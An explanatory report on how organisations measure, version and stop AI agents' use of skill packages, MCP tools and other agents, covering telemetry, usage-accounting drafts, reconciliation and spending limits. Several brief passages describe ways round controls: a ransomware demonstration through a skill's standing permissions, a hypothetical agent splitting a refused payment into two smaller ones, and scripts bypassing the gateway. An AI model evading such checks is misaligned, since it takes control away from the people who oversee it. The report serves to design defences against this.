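# How organisations measure, change and end AI agents' use of external skills

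## What is an agent skill, and what does it mean to control its invocation?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software. The model only produces text. A program around it, the runtime, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening files, running scripts and sending requests over a network, and returns the results to the model. A skill is a capability that the agent can use through the runtime without anyone retraining the model. An invocation is one use of a skill, from the decision to use it to its last effect. Many invocations have only minor effects, such as tidying a spreadsheet. Others send money or delete records, and the organisation responsible for the outcome often owns only part of the systems involved. How much control it has depends first on what kind of skill the agent is using.

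### Three forms of skill

In the narrowest sense, a skill is an instruction package, a folder of written guidance for one kind of task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents find and load as they need them. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which has a short structured header followed by instructions in ordinary language. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. Most packages are short. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces and found a mean length of 2,078 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or roughly 1,500 English words.

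The format has spread quickly. Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and support in more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the announcement gives no counting method. Installations are also a poor measure of use, since an agent may never load an installed skill. The number of skills is uncertain too. Cao and colleagues' crawlers returned 775,790 records, but only 29,416 remained after the researchers removed duplicates within each marketplace. They had searched with 110 keywords, and one skill can match many of them.

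The recipient is the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with Block and OpenAI in 2025. It now holds the standard's name, logo, code repositories and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals. Anthropic has proposed starting with a roadmap that covers versioned releases, a formal proposal process and security guidance. Versioned releases would fill a gap, because the specification has so far had no version number, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out. A package can optionally list its own version number in its header, but a buyer cannot yet require that it conform to a numbered release of the format.

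The second form is a tool on a remote server. An agent usually reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, every pairing of an AI application with a tool could need its own adapter, so ten applications and twenty tools might mean 200 of them. With MCP, a server publishes a list of its tools and the parameters each one accepts, and any compatible application can call them. The code runs on the provider's machines, the provider being whoever publishes a skill or operates the service behind it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, when the company handed MCP to the same foundation. (MCP servers can also run on the user's own computer, in which case much of what follows about remote code does not apply.)

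A skill can also be a service provided by another agent, usually through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP defines how an agent calls a capability, while A2A defines how one agent asks another to do work. The second agent advertises what it can do in a document called an Agent Card, accepts a task, sends progress updates and returns a result. It does not have to reveal its plans, prompts or tools, an arrangement Xiong and colleagues call opaque execution. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their internals, but Xiong and colleagues concede that it makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder.

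The boundaries between these forms are blurring. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic announced a public beta in which MCP servers can deliver instruction packages as well as tools. According to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026), such a skill updates together with the server and the user installs nothing. A companion feature, Tasks, lets a server run an entire agent loop in the background while the caller sees what looks like one tool call. A skill's label is therefore a weaker guide to who controls it than it used to be. Control depends on who holds the instructions and on whose machines the code runs.

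### A payment, step by step

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that pays suppliers using version 1.4 of a payment package installed on the company's own machines. The package's SKILL.md file contains instructions for the model to match each invoice to a purchase order, ask an employee for approval above 5,000 euros, and then call a payment tool on the provider's MCP server. This example and its figures are invented. The version number 1.4 applies only to the package folder. The provider's payment service has its own release history, which the company may never see.

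An organisation may also have a registry, a gateway or both. A registry is a catalogue of existing skills that records their versions, owners and status. A gateway is a server that the agent's calls to external skills pass through, and it can record, refuse or limit those calls. If an organisation has neither, only the runtime and the provider can control the agent's use of skills.

Cao and colleagues divide the use of a skill into discovery, interpretation, execution and completion. A finer division helps when deciding how to control a skill, because their execution stage includes steps that different parties control. When a company uses a skill to pay an invoice for 4,800 euros, for example, execution includes both the company sending the request and the money being transferred.

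The first step is discovery, in which the runtime shows the model the names and short descriptions of the available skills, but not their full instructions. The runtime may find these skills in a local folder, in the company's registry or on the web. For skills on the web, specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention, led by the infrastructure company Cloudflare, in which a published index gives each skill's name, type, description, address and SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Control is easiest at the discovery step because the model is unlikely to choose a skill it has never seen. Some products already support central management at this step. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reports that administrators on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can manage skills from one hub and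 push them to every user.

Next, the model compares the request with the descriptions and selects the payment package. This happens inside the model, and the other components receive only the outcome. The runtime can narrow the options beforehand or block the choice afterwards. The provider also has some indirect influence if it wrote the description the model reads.

The runtime then activates the skill by loading its instructions, which adds the contents of SKILL.md to the model's input. The package can then affect everything the agent does for the rest of the session, including actions unrelated to payments. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the format's security problems to this step. A skill file consists of instructions, and the format has no structural boundary between instructions and data.

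After checking the purchase order, the model writes a request to pay 4,800 euros to the supplier's account. The runtime sends it, through the gateway if there is one. This is the last moment at which the company can alter or refuse the payment itself. MCP allows such a check, because the host application stands between the model and the server, but does not supply one. Xiong and colleagues observe that even a perfectly accurate tool description does not ensure that a particular call is authorised or makes sense in context.

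A script inside the package might also bypass the gateway by opening its own network connection, if the runtime allows it. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md file runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. Any claim about whether skills are confined therefore applies only to a specific deployment.

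The provider then carries out the external effect by debiting the company and crediting the supplier. The company's software cannot see this happen and can only query the provider about it. A partial exception is Elicitation, a feature that lets an MCP server pause mid-call to put a question to the user. ITmedia mentions spending and deleting data as intended uses. The pause would give the company a second chance to refuse, but only if the provider has built it into its tool.

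Finally, the provider returns a result, the gateway may inspect it, and the runtime passes it to the model. Blocking the result does not reverse the payment, and an agent that sees no confirmation may try to pay again.

The table shows what each component can do at each step, assuming the gateway sits between the runtime and the remote server.

| Step | Runtime | Gateway | Registry | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
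| Discovery | Observe, alter, block | The same, for listings that pass through it | Observe, alter, block | Can alter the description it publishes |
| Selection by the model | Observe the outcome; narrow or refuse the choice | None | None | Indirect influence through the description |
| Loading | Observe, alter, block | Only if a server delivers the instructions through it | None, unless the runtime checks a skill's status first | None over an installed copy; full over instructions it serves live |
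| Call | Observe, alter, block | The same, for calls that pass through it | None, unless the runtime or gateway checks status first | Observe, refuse |
| External effect | None directly | None directly | None | Observe; alter or block while the payment system still allows it |
| Result | Observe, alter, block | The same, for results that pass through it | None | Observe, alter, block |

When an agent uses another agent's service, the row for the external effect covers much more. The second agent may call its own tools or delegate to a third agent, and all of that happens on the provider's side.

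### The lifecycle around the invocation

Some of the most consequential decisions about a skill are made outside any particular invocation. Li and colleagues divide a skill's history into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. In the payment example, a developer writes the package, a marketplace or registry offers it, the company installs and approves it, and the agent uses it.

In the trust model that Li and colleagues describe, a user approves a skill once, and the skill can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without a further prompt. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used these lasting permissions to run live ransomware through a skill. Even a careful review at installation offers little protection if the skill later downloads different code.

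The four phases stop too early for an organisation that has to retire skills as well as adopt them. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a life cycle as running "from conception through retirement", and its model for AI systems includes monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement after deployment. Skills need those later stages too. Cao and colleagues discarded 2,067 of the 13,564 relevant skills they had found, about 15 per cent, because the source repositories no longer existed. Copies installed before a repository is deleted continue to work, but without an evident owner or updates.

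In the payment example, the package and the payment service have separate lifecycles. The company decides when to retire version 1.4 of the package, and the provider decides when to change or close the service. Either can act without the other's consent, and either decision can break the arrangement or, worse, alter it without breaking it.

### Controllability

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, is an international technical specification on control in this sense. First published in April 2024, it sets out a framework for making automated AI systems controllable and for checking that they are. The framework covers observing and changing a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, the response to uncertainty during the transfer, and verification and validation.

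The introduction to ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes controllability as a matter of degree and the controller as "a human or another external agent". Together with the specification's scope, this gives a working definition of controllability as the degree to which an external person or system can observe and change the AI system's state. The controller can therefore be a finance officer with a stop button or a gateway that automatically refuses payments to unknown accounts.

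Intervention, on this view, involves a handover. The draft text published by BSI, the British standards body, describes a "transfer of control" between the AI system and the human or other external agent. The published introduction adds that a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time and complexity and interrupt the system as little as possible. It also warns that either side may be uncertain during the handover. In the payment example, this uncertainty arises if an employee presses stop just after the call has left the gateway, because neither the employee nor the agent has confirmation that the supplier has received the money.

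TS 8200 covers automated AI systems in general. It appeared seven months before MCP and eighteen months before Agent Skills, so applying it to skills takes some interpretation. No published standard seems to define the term "controllable invocation", so it is best read as a plain description of an invocation that someone outside the agent can measure, change and end.

Controllability and reliability are often confused, but the ISO/IEC vocabulary standard lists them as separate properties of a trustworthy system. An organisation can improve one without improving the other. A purchasing agent that has paid ten thousand invoices correctly is reliable, but it is uncontrollable if nobody can halt it when fraudsters take over a supplier's account. An agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong may still be fully controllable if every payment waits at a gateway for approval.

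The 5,000-euro limit in the example is a sentence in SKILL.md, so it works only if the model follows it. Models usually do follow such sentences, but the company is then relying on the behaviour of the component it wants to control. A rule in the gateway that refuses any payment above 5,000 euros without a recorded approval works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The skill format does little to turn written instructions into enforced rules. A package can declare which capabilities it needs, but Li and colleagues point out that the specification includes no enforcement of the declaration. Xiong and colleagues describe AGENTS.md, a file of project-specific instructions for agents, as an overlay that "constrains" what an agent may do. That word is questionable for the same reason, since text that the model reads cannot, by itself, do more than influence it.

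The model's obedience still matters. Suppose the gateway refuses a payment of 9,000 euros and the agent, still trying to settle the invoice, sends two payments of 4,500, which the rule allows. The designers of an external control have to anticipate other ways a capable model might get the same result, and they have to block more of them when the model is less likely to cooperate.

### Measurement, change and termination

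Controlling invocation means being able to measure, change and end agents' use of a skill. An organisation may be able to measure that use but not change or end it.

Measurement is the ability to establish which skill and version an agent used, how much it used them, and with what effect. It includes metering, which records use in defined units such as calls, time, tokens or money. Metering is comparatively easy where a call crosses a network, but it is much harder to determine which of an agent's actions resulted from a set of loaded instructions. In terms of TS 8200, measurement is the observation of state. The other two abilities depend on it because an organisation cannot, for example, stop a payment it does not know about.

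Change is the ability to decide which version of a skill runs and when a new one replaces it. The basic method is pinning, which fixes an agent to one exact version. Change also includes the ability to refuse an update, which the company lacks when the provider updates a service in place.

Termination covers several different acts. Cancellation is a request to stop an invocation that has already begun. Revocation removes the permission or credential that allows further invocations. Withdrawal makes a skill unavailable altogether, which includes removing its installed copies and its access. None of these undoes a payment that has gone through. The company needs compensation for that, meaning a later action that offsets the effect, such as a refund. A refund usually requires the cooperation of whoever now has the money.

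How far each ability reaches depends on the form of the skill.

| Form of skill | Measurement | Change | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction package on the organisation's machines | The runtime can record activations and script runs; the influence of the instructions on later actions is hard to trace | The organisation can freeze the exact files, but not any remote service that they call | The organisation can stop scripts and delete copies; instructions already loaded stay in the session until it ends or the runtime clears them |
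| Tool on a remote server, through MCP | The runtime or gateway can record each call and its result; the provider alone sees the processing in between | The organisation can reject a changed tool description, but cannot freeze the code behind the tool | The organisation can block further calls at once; stopping a call in progress needs the provider's cooperation |
| Service of another agent | The organisation can record the task, the progress updates and the returned product, but not the steps between them | The organisation can choose which agent receives the task, but not that agent's model, prompts or tools | The organisation can ask for cancellation and send no more tasks; onward calls by the other agent lie beyond its reach |

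Control weakens down the table, most clearly in the column for change. The payment skill spans the first two rows, with its instructions in the first and its effects in the second, and the company can control the payment only as much as the weaker of the two allows. The company can keep version 1.4 unchanged for years, with a matching fingerprint on every machine, while the provider changes how the payment tool rounds currencies, handles duplicate requests or screens recipients. An auditor who compared the folders would find no difference, even though the agent would be making payments differently.

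When an MCP server delivers a skill live, the skill's instructions no longer belong in the first row. This is attractive because the user has nothing to install, but the company has no fixed copy of the instructions unless its runtime or gateway keeps one. For a skill that moves money, a company has to weigh the convenience of automatic updates against the provider's ability to change both the tool and the guidance on how to use it in one release.

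## How can an organisation measure its agents' use of skills?

A usage figure for a skill can count activations, calls or external effects. An activation is one loading of the skill's instructions. A call is one request that the agent's software sends to a tool or to another agent. An external effect is a change outside the agent's own software, such as money leaving an account. These counts can differ widely, so a report that gives only a number of "uses" is ambiguous.

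Suppose the purchasing agent starts a session, loads the payment package once and settles twelve invoices. One request times out and the runtime sends it again. The company now has one activation, thirteen calls and, if the provider recognised the repeated request, twelve payments. If the provider did not recognise it, there are thirteen payments and one supplier has received its money twice. (All figures for the purchasing agent are invented, here and below.)

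An agent can also load the package and then make no call because the invoice does not match a purchase order. It can also call the payment tool without loading the package, since the MCP server lists the tool whether or not the model has read SKILL.md. Such a call deserves attention because the model has not read the instruction to ask for approval above 5,000 euros. The company can find these calls only if it records activations and calls separately and can tell which session each belongs to.

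No single component can count all three quantities.

| Quantity | Runtime | Gateway | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | All of them, if the runtime logs loading | Only deliveries of instructions that pass through it | None for an installed copy; deliveries, though not loads, for instructions it serves live |
| Calls | Those it sends itself; it may miss connections that a script opens | Those that pass through it, including any it refuses | Those that arrive, including any that bypassed the gateway |
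| External effects | Only what the returned results report | Only what the returned results report | Those in its own systems, but not always what follows from them elsewhere |

For payments, the company can also check its bank statement, which is valuable if the bank and the provider are separate firms. For other effects, the nearest equivalent is the log of the affected system, such as the mail server or the database.

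Even a simple count of calls depends on where the organisation counts them. If the gateway automatically repeats a failed request, the runtime records one call and the provider records two, and both counts are correct.

### Recording calls with OpenTelemetry

Many companies will already have some of this data in their monitoring systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for such data. Its basic record is the span, which contains the start time, end time and named fields for one operation. Spans from the same task share a trace identifier, so an engineer can follow the task from the employee's request through the model to the payment tool.

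In OpenTelemetry's documentation, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool execution, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one for each agent run. A newer version of the agent conventions separates agents that run inside the caller's process from remote agent services. *MCP* adds fields for Model Context Protocol messages. Some of these records contribute more to a usage count than others.

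| Record | What it describes | Useful fields | Limits for metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent span, remote | A request to an agent service in another process | Agent identifier, name and version; conversation; token counts; server address | Token counts are recommended, not required |
| Agent span, internal | A run of an agent in the caller's process | Mostly the same, without the server address | As above |
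| Tool span | One execution of a tool | Tool name, call identifier, type of error | No standard field for the tool's version; arguments and results are off by default |
| MCP fields | A protocol message, such as a tool call or a cancellation notice | Method name, session identifier, protocol version | The version is that of the protocol, not of the tool |

The April 2026 texts list no operation for loading a skill, so a company that wants to count activations has to define its own span that records the package's name, version and fingerprint. It has to do the same for a remote tool's version, if the provider discloses one.

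OpenTelemetry leaves out a tool call's arguments unless the user opts in, because they may contain sensitive information. A trace of the purchasing agent would therefore show that it called the payment tool at 10:14 and that the call succeeded, but not that the amount was 4,800 euros. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive or bulky content store it separately, under its own access controls, and put a reference in the span. A company could also add only the fields it needs, such as amount, currency and invoice number, as custom attributes.

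Tool calls and cached tokens are easy to count twice in these records. A tool call through MCP can produce both a tool span and an MCP span, so anyone who adds up spans may count the call twice. Adding cached tokens to OpenTelemetry's input token count may also count them twice, because that count should already include them. If the input count is 100 and the cache count is 50, the total input is 100.

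Sampling can cause the opposite error, an undercount. Monitoring systems often keep only a fraction of traces to save storage. This is reasonable for finding slow operations, but it can't establish whether the agent made 979 payments or 980, so payment records have to go to a store that keeps all of them.

The field names may also change. According to a release history from the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider, version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, and version 1.41 split the agent span and added reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry asks that existing software keep emitting the older fields by default until users opt in to the new ones. Two agents in one company can therefore use different names for the same quantity, and a query written for one would return nothing for the other.

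OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for all the generative AI conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The conventions there still had the status "Development". Wang writes for TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, but these are simple facts about a public repository. They give an organisation reason to record which version of the conventions it used to produce a set of figures. It perhaps need not wait for an official release, since a homemade format would be no more stable.

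A company can match its records with the provider's only if both contain a shared identifier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has documented how a client can send OpenTelemetry's trace identifier in the `_meta` field of an MCP message. Some software, including the protocol's C# development kit, already does this. If the provider keeps the identifier, both sides can find their records of the same piece of work, but the identifier does not show that either record is accurate.

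### The May 2026 draft on usage accounting

OpenTelemetry mainly helps a company understand its own systems. A provider that bills for calls needs records that its customer can check, and the customer needs a way to contest them. *Verifiable Usage Accounting for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common structure for such records.

The proposal by Zhang and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an IETF standard, and its five authors, all at the Chinese company AsiaInfo Technologies, intended it to become an informational document at most. In July 2026 the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual draft with no publication stream, and it was due to expire on 8 November 2026. A buyer can use it as a list of what a usable record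 should contain.

The first object is the **accounting context**, which sets the scope for matching the parties' records. For a batch of supplier payments, the context would identify the company, the gateway, the agent and the task. It would also refer to the applicable policy, give a period of validity and limit what either party may disclose. Zhang and colleagues forbid using it as proof of authorisation unless it refers to separate, verifiable evidence. This is sensible, since opening an account for a task does not mean anyone has approved a payment.

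A **metering profile** sets how the parties will measure usage within that context. It covers the categories of use, the required evidence, the level of aggregation and how to issue corrections. If the parties have no compatible profile, the gateway may refuse the interaction, keep only local accounts or export a minimal summary. The profile would be a good place to agree whether a retry counts as a second call, although the draft does not list this.

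Each quantity in the profile is a **measurement dimension**, with a unit, a method and a scope such as "per tool call". The method is especially useful to a customer because it shows whether a value was observed, reported by the provider, estimated or sampled. In the draft's example, the input, output and reasoning token counts are provider-reported, while processing time is observed. The example labels the total token count "derived", a method missing from the draft's list, which is a sign of how early the draft is.

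How to calculate total token use depends on what the provider counts as output. The example adds 1,832 input tokens, 412 output tokens and 960 reasoning tokens to get 3,204, which is correct only if the output count excludes reasoning tokens. If a provider's output count already includes them, adding all three figures would count the reasoning tokens twice.

The **usage event record** describes one event, such as a tool call. It gives the time, agent, target, measured values, result and observation point, which is the component that detected the event. A payment of 4,800 euros could therefore have two records, one from the gateway and one from the provider. Any record that a system might retransmit, correct or export through several gateways must include information for ordering it or detecting duplicates.

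In the draft's examples, each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone deletes record 37, record 38 still refers to it, so a reader can tell that a record is missing. But the chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, and it cannot reveal the deletion of the latest record unless another party has a copy.

An **evidence reference** connects a record to something that supports it, such as a signature, a receipt or a person's confirmation. For a payment above 5,000 euros, it could point to the employee's approval. The reference may contain only a fingerprint of the evidence, so the company does not have to disclose the document. If the evidence is unavailable for privacy or retention reasons, the record has to indicate this.

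Zhang and colleagues also require recipients not to treat a record as verified merely because its format is valid. Even a valid signature shows only who vouches for the number and that nobody has altered it since, and a provider can sign an inflated count as easily as a correct one. They warn in the draft that parties may inflate, suppress or shift usage values, but give no data on how often this happens.

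These objects all describe usage, and none contains a price. Zhang and colleagues call this separation of accounting facts from business charging their key design principle. It helps in a dispute, because the company and the provider can agree that there were 40 retries while disagreeing over whether the contract makes retries chargeable. If the only record were an amount in euros, they would have to work out the count, the tariff and any discount before they knew what they disagreed about. The company also needs the usage facts for audits and limits, where the provider's tariff is irrelevant.

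The separation is weaker for the draft's "standard compute unit", a normalised measure of computing work. One example assigns 1,200 of these units to a tool call, but the draft leaves their calibration to each profile. A provider that redefined the unit could raise its bills without changing its published price, and a customer would have trouble noticing.

The draft has other practical gaps. Most of its fields are recommendations, and it prescribes no file format or transport, so two systems that follow it might be unable to read each other's records. None of its eleven categories of use is specifically for loading an instruction package. Zhang and colleagues also advise parties to limit or rotate identifiers to prevent tracking, but the parties need stable identifiers to match their records.

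### A reconciliation

Over one month, the company's gateway forwards 980 payment calls, 40 of which are retries, so the company meant to make 940 payments. The provider bills for 1,010 calls, 70 more than that. Retries account for 40 of the extra calls, and the other 30 do not appear in the gateway's records.

To separate the two groups, the company needs two identifiers for every call: a request identifier, which stands for the intended payment and stays the same across every attempt to make it, and an attempt identifier, which is new each time. The provider has to store both and return them in an itemised bill, because a monthly total alone would let the company calculate the gap of 30 but not investigate it.

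The tool call identifier in OpenTelemetry is not enough to link repeated attempts at the same action. When the runtime repeats a failed request, it may keep the identifier, but when the model retries, it normally produces a new tool call with a new identifier. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for connecting agents on the Kubernetes platform, notes that agents' retries often involve changed arguments, altered prompts or a different tool. It proposes linking the attempts through a common trace identifier. That works for a single action, but a trace may cover a whole batch of invoices, in which case its identifier cannot distinguish a second attempt at one invoice from a first attempt at the next. A request identifier based on the supplier and invoice number avoids this problem, provided the company's software assigns it rather than the model.

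The company first matches attempt identifiers between the gateway's records and the provider's bill, because a gap of 30 could consist of 35 calls missing from the gateway's records and 5 missing from the provider's. Suppose all 980 attempts in the gateway's records also appear in the bill. Grouping them by request identifier gives 940 payments and 40 repeated attempts. The company can then check the contract to see whether the repeats are chargeable, and the bank statement to see whether any of them paid a supplier twice.

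The remaining 30 calls could have several causes, which tend to leave different traces.

| What the itemised bill contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A known request identifier with an unknown attempt identifier | Software beyond the gateway repeated the call, possibly the provider's own |
| An unknown request identifier with the company's credential | A script, another agent or a test system bypassed the gateway, or someone stole the credential |
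| An attempt identifier from the previous or next month | The two sides use different time zones or cut-off dates |
| Several charges for one attempt, or charges for status queries | The provider bills in a different unit |
| Attempt identifiers that fall in a gap in the gateway's numbering | The gateway lost its own records |
| No usable identifier | The provider made an error, inflated the bill or failed to store the identifiers |

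A small discrepancy in a bill can be a sign of large payments that bypassed the gateway. At 20 cents each, the 30 calls would cost only 6 euros, but if they were real payments averaging 2,000 euros, 60,000 euros has left the account. The accounts department should therefore look for 30 extra debits before it disputes the fees. A stricter control that required every effect to match a record would raise the alarm at the first of these payments.

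If a disagreement remains, Zhang and colleagues allow for a correction that refers to the original record and indicates whether the correction replaces, amends, reverses or annotates that record. They also define a dispute record containing the contested entries, the reason for the dispute and the evidence. They leave arbitration, liability and compensation to others, so the contract has to specify whose count applies when the evidence is incomplete.

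The company can count calls itself at its gateway, but it cannot measure the computing work or tokens used inside the provider's service. It can only check whether the provider's figures are plausible, for example by comparing similar requests. A price per call is therefore easier to audit than a price per unit of computation, even if the latter better reflects the provider's costs.

### Spending limits

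A usage record arrives after a call, but a spending limit has to act before the call. The obvious design can let spending exceed the limit when several calls arrive together. In this design, the gateway compares the money already spent with a daily limit, allows a call if the total is below the limit, and adds the cost when the call finishes. If k calls of cost c arrive at once, all of them may pass the check before the gateway has added any of their costs. If the total was just below the limit, spending can then exceed the limit by almost k times c.

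If a company has a limit of 50,000 euros and has already spent 49,999, ten simultaneous payments of 4,800 euros can all pass a check that only tests whether spending is still below the limit. The total then reaches 97,999 euros. A better check tests whether the amount spent plus the new payment would exceed the limit, and it would refuse all ten. But if the company had spent 45,200 euros, each payment considered alone would fit exactly. All ten would still pass, bringing the total to 93,200 euros. For k simultaneous payments of c euros each, the better check therefore reduces the maximum excess only from almost k × c to (k − 1) × c.

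The remedy is to reserve the cost before execution. The gateway checks that

spent + reserved + c ≤ limit

and, in the same indivisible step, adds c to the reserved amount. With 45,200 euros spent, the first payment reserves the remaining 4,800 euros and the gateway refuses the other nine. When a payment finishes, the gateway moves its actual cost from "reserved" to "spent" and releases any surplus. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the total cannot exceed the limit.

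The check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step. If the company runs several gateways, they must share a counter or each have a separate part of the budget. The limit also covers only calls that pass through the gateways, so the 30 unexplained calls in the reconciliation could have exceeded any limit without triggering it.

If a payment request times out and the gateway releases the reservation, the payment may still go through, and the company would then count spent money as available. It is safer to hold the reservation until a status query or the bank statement shows whether the payment went through. A retry with the same request identifier should use the existing reservation if the provider treats both attempts as one payment. Otherwise, each attempt needs its own reservation.

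The amount of a payment is known in advance, but the cost of a model's or another agent's work often isn't. The gateway has to reserve the maximum cost, which might be the largest permitted output multiplied by the price per token. Most calls will cost less than this, so the company will sometimes refuse work it could have afforded. It can reduce this loss by setting lower maximums, or accept a small overrun where the stakes are low. For supplier payments, a few unnecessary refusals seem better than overspending.

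A cumulative limit also helps against an agent that splits an invoice to stay below the 5,000-euro approval threshold. A gateway that adds up all payments to the same supplier, or against the same invoice, would catch the second instalment.

### Which effects did the skill cause?

A log can show that the runtime loaded version 1.4 of the payment package at 10:12 and that the agent paid a supplier at 10:14, but not that the package caused the payment, which the agent might have made without it. By 10:14 the model's input may also contain the employee's request, the invoice, an email marked urgent and the instructions of two other skills. The model produces its next action from all of this text, and no field in the log connects the action with a particular sentence in the input.

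Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because its answer is also generated text and may be plausible without being accurate.

Noma Security makes the same distinction in a white paper on MCP servers and skills. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Noma found that defenders can see the parameters and response of an MCP call and match them to known actions. When an agent loads an instruction package, defenders can see the loading and perhaps a later deletion or email, but linking the two "comes down to guesswork". Noma concludes that most organisations have governed only the half they can observe.

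This finding comes from Noma, a vendor with a commercial interest in problems that need new security tools. Its researchers examined "hundreds" of popular servers and skills, but Help Net Security's account gives no exact sample or selection method, so the claim about most organisations is hard to assess. The claim about causes is better supported because it follows from how a model uses its input and does not depend on Noma's sample.

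Organisations can do somewhat better than guesswork. If an agent runs a script from the skill package's folder, the runtime can attribute that step directly to the skill. It can also record which of the package's reference files the agent opened. A single log isn't enough to establish a cause, but a company can run the same tasks with and without the skill and compare the outcomes.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, measured the difference in agents' pass rates with and without skills. They used 87 tasks from eight fields, each with an automatic test of the final result, and the 232 skills supplied with those tasks. For each combination of three models and three runtimes, they ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, always in a fresh environment, for a total of 4,698 runs.

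The skills raised the overall pass rate in all nine combinations of model and runtime, by between 4.60 and 19.54 percentage points. The largest gain was for GPT-5.5 in the OpenCode runtime, from 24.14 to 43.68 per cent, and the smallest was for Qwen3.5-27B in Codex, from 2.30 to 6.90 per cent. Since every combination used the same tasks and skills, a skill's effect evidently depends on the model and runtime, so a company has to measure it with its own.

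On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and agent software and harmed others. On an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. The skills favoured integer programming, an exact optimisation method that the model struggled to apply. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, and in one of them it switched to a simpler method after its solver process was terminated.

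Some of the 32 reversals are probably chance. With three runs, one lucky pass raises a task's pass rate by 33 points. If a skill had no effect on a task that every combination passes half the time, it would still appear to help at least one of the nine combinations and harm at least one other about 95 per cent of the time. Few real tasks will be so evenly balanced, and the exam case, with three passes against three failures, is much harder to attribute to chance. The overall gains are more reliable than the results for individual tasks because they average over all 87.

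In the runs with skills, the prompt included an explicit request to consult and use them, but the runs without skills omitted this request. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the skills and the request. Without that request, an agent may never load an installed skill, so the benefit in ordinary use could be smaller.

The purchasing company can use the same method to measure outcomes that matter to it. It might give the agent 200 old invoices above 5,000 euros, connect it to a simulated payment service, and run each invoice once with the package and once without. Suppose the agent pays without asking for approval in 6 cases with the package and 31 without. The package has then reduced such payments by 12.5 percentage points, from 15.5 to 3 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 5.5 points. The company could then remove only the sentence about approval and run the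 test again to find out how much of the difference is due to that sentence.

Such a test gives an average effect, but an investigator may want to know whether one particular payment depended on the package. The closest substitute for a direct answer is to replay the session many times, with and without the package, from the point where the agent loaded it. If the agent makes the payment in 48 of 50 replays with the package and in 5 of 50 without it, the probability that the package was necessary for the original payment is at least (0.96 − 0.10) / 0.96, or about 90 per cent, ignoring sampling error.

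A replay requires the same model, the same package, an accurate simulation of the provider's tool and the complete input, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default. If the provider has changed the tool since the original payment, the replay may give the wrong answer.

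## How can a skill be changed without agents using an unapproved version?

When an organisation approves a skill, it approves the behaviour its reviewers saw. Four things can later change that behaviour: the instructions, the code in the package, the remote service the skill calls, and the model that reads the instructions. In the purchasing example, a developer could reword the approval rule in SKILL.md or replace a script that checks supplier accounts. Even if nobody touches the package, the provider could alter its payment tool, or the company could move the agent to a newer model.

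### What version numbers and digests detect

Pinning the purchasing agent to a digest is safer than pinning it to a version number such as "1.4". A digest is computed from the package's contents, so it changes with every edit, whereas someone has to remember to raise a version number. If they forget, two different packages could both be labelled "1.4".

| What changes | Does a version number detect it? | Does a digest of the package detect it? | What else can reveal it |
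|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Only if the author raises the number | Yes | A comparison of the old and new text |
| Bundled code | Only if the author raises the number | Yes, if the digest covers every file | A comparison of the files; a record of what the scripts download |
| Remote service behind an unchanged interface | Only if the provider publishes a version for the service and keeps it accurate | No | Notices from the provider; repeated test calls |
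| Model | No | No | The model's identifier in the agent's configuration; repeated tests |

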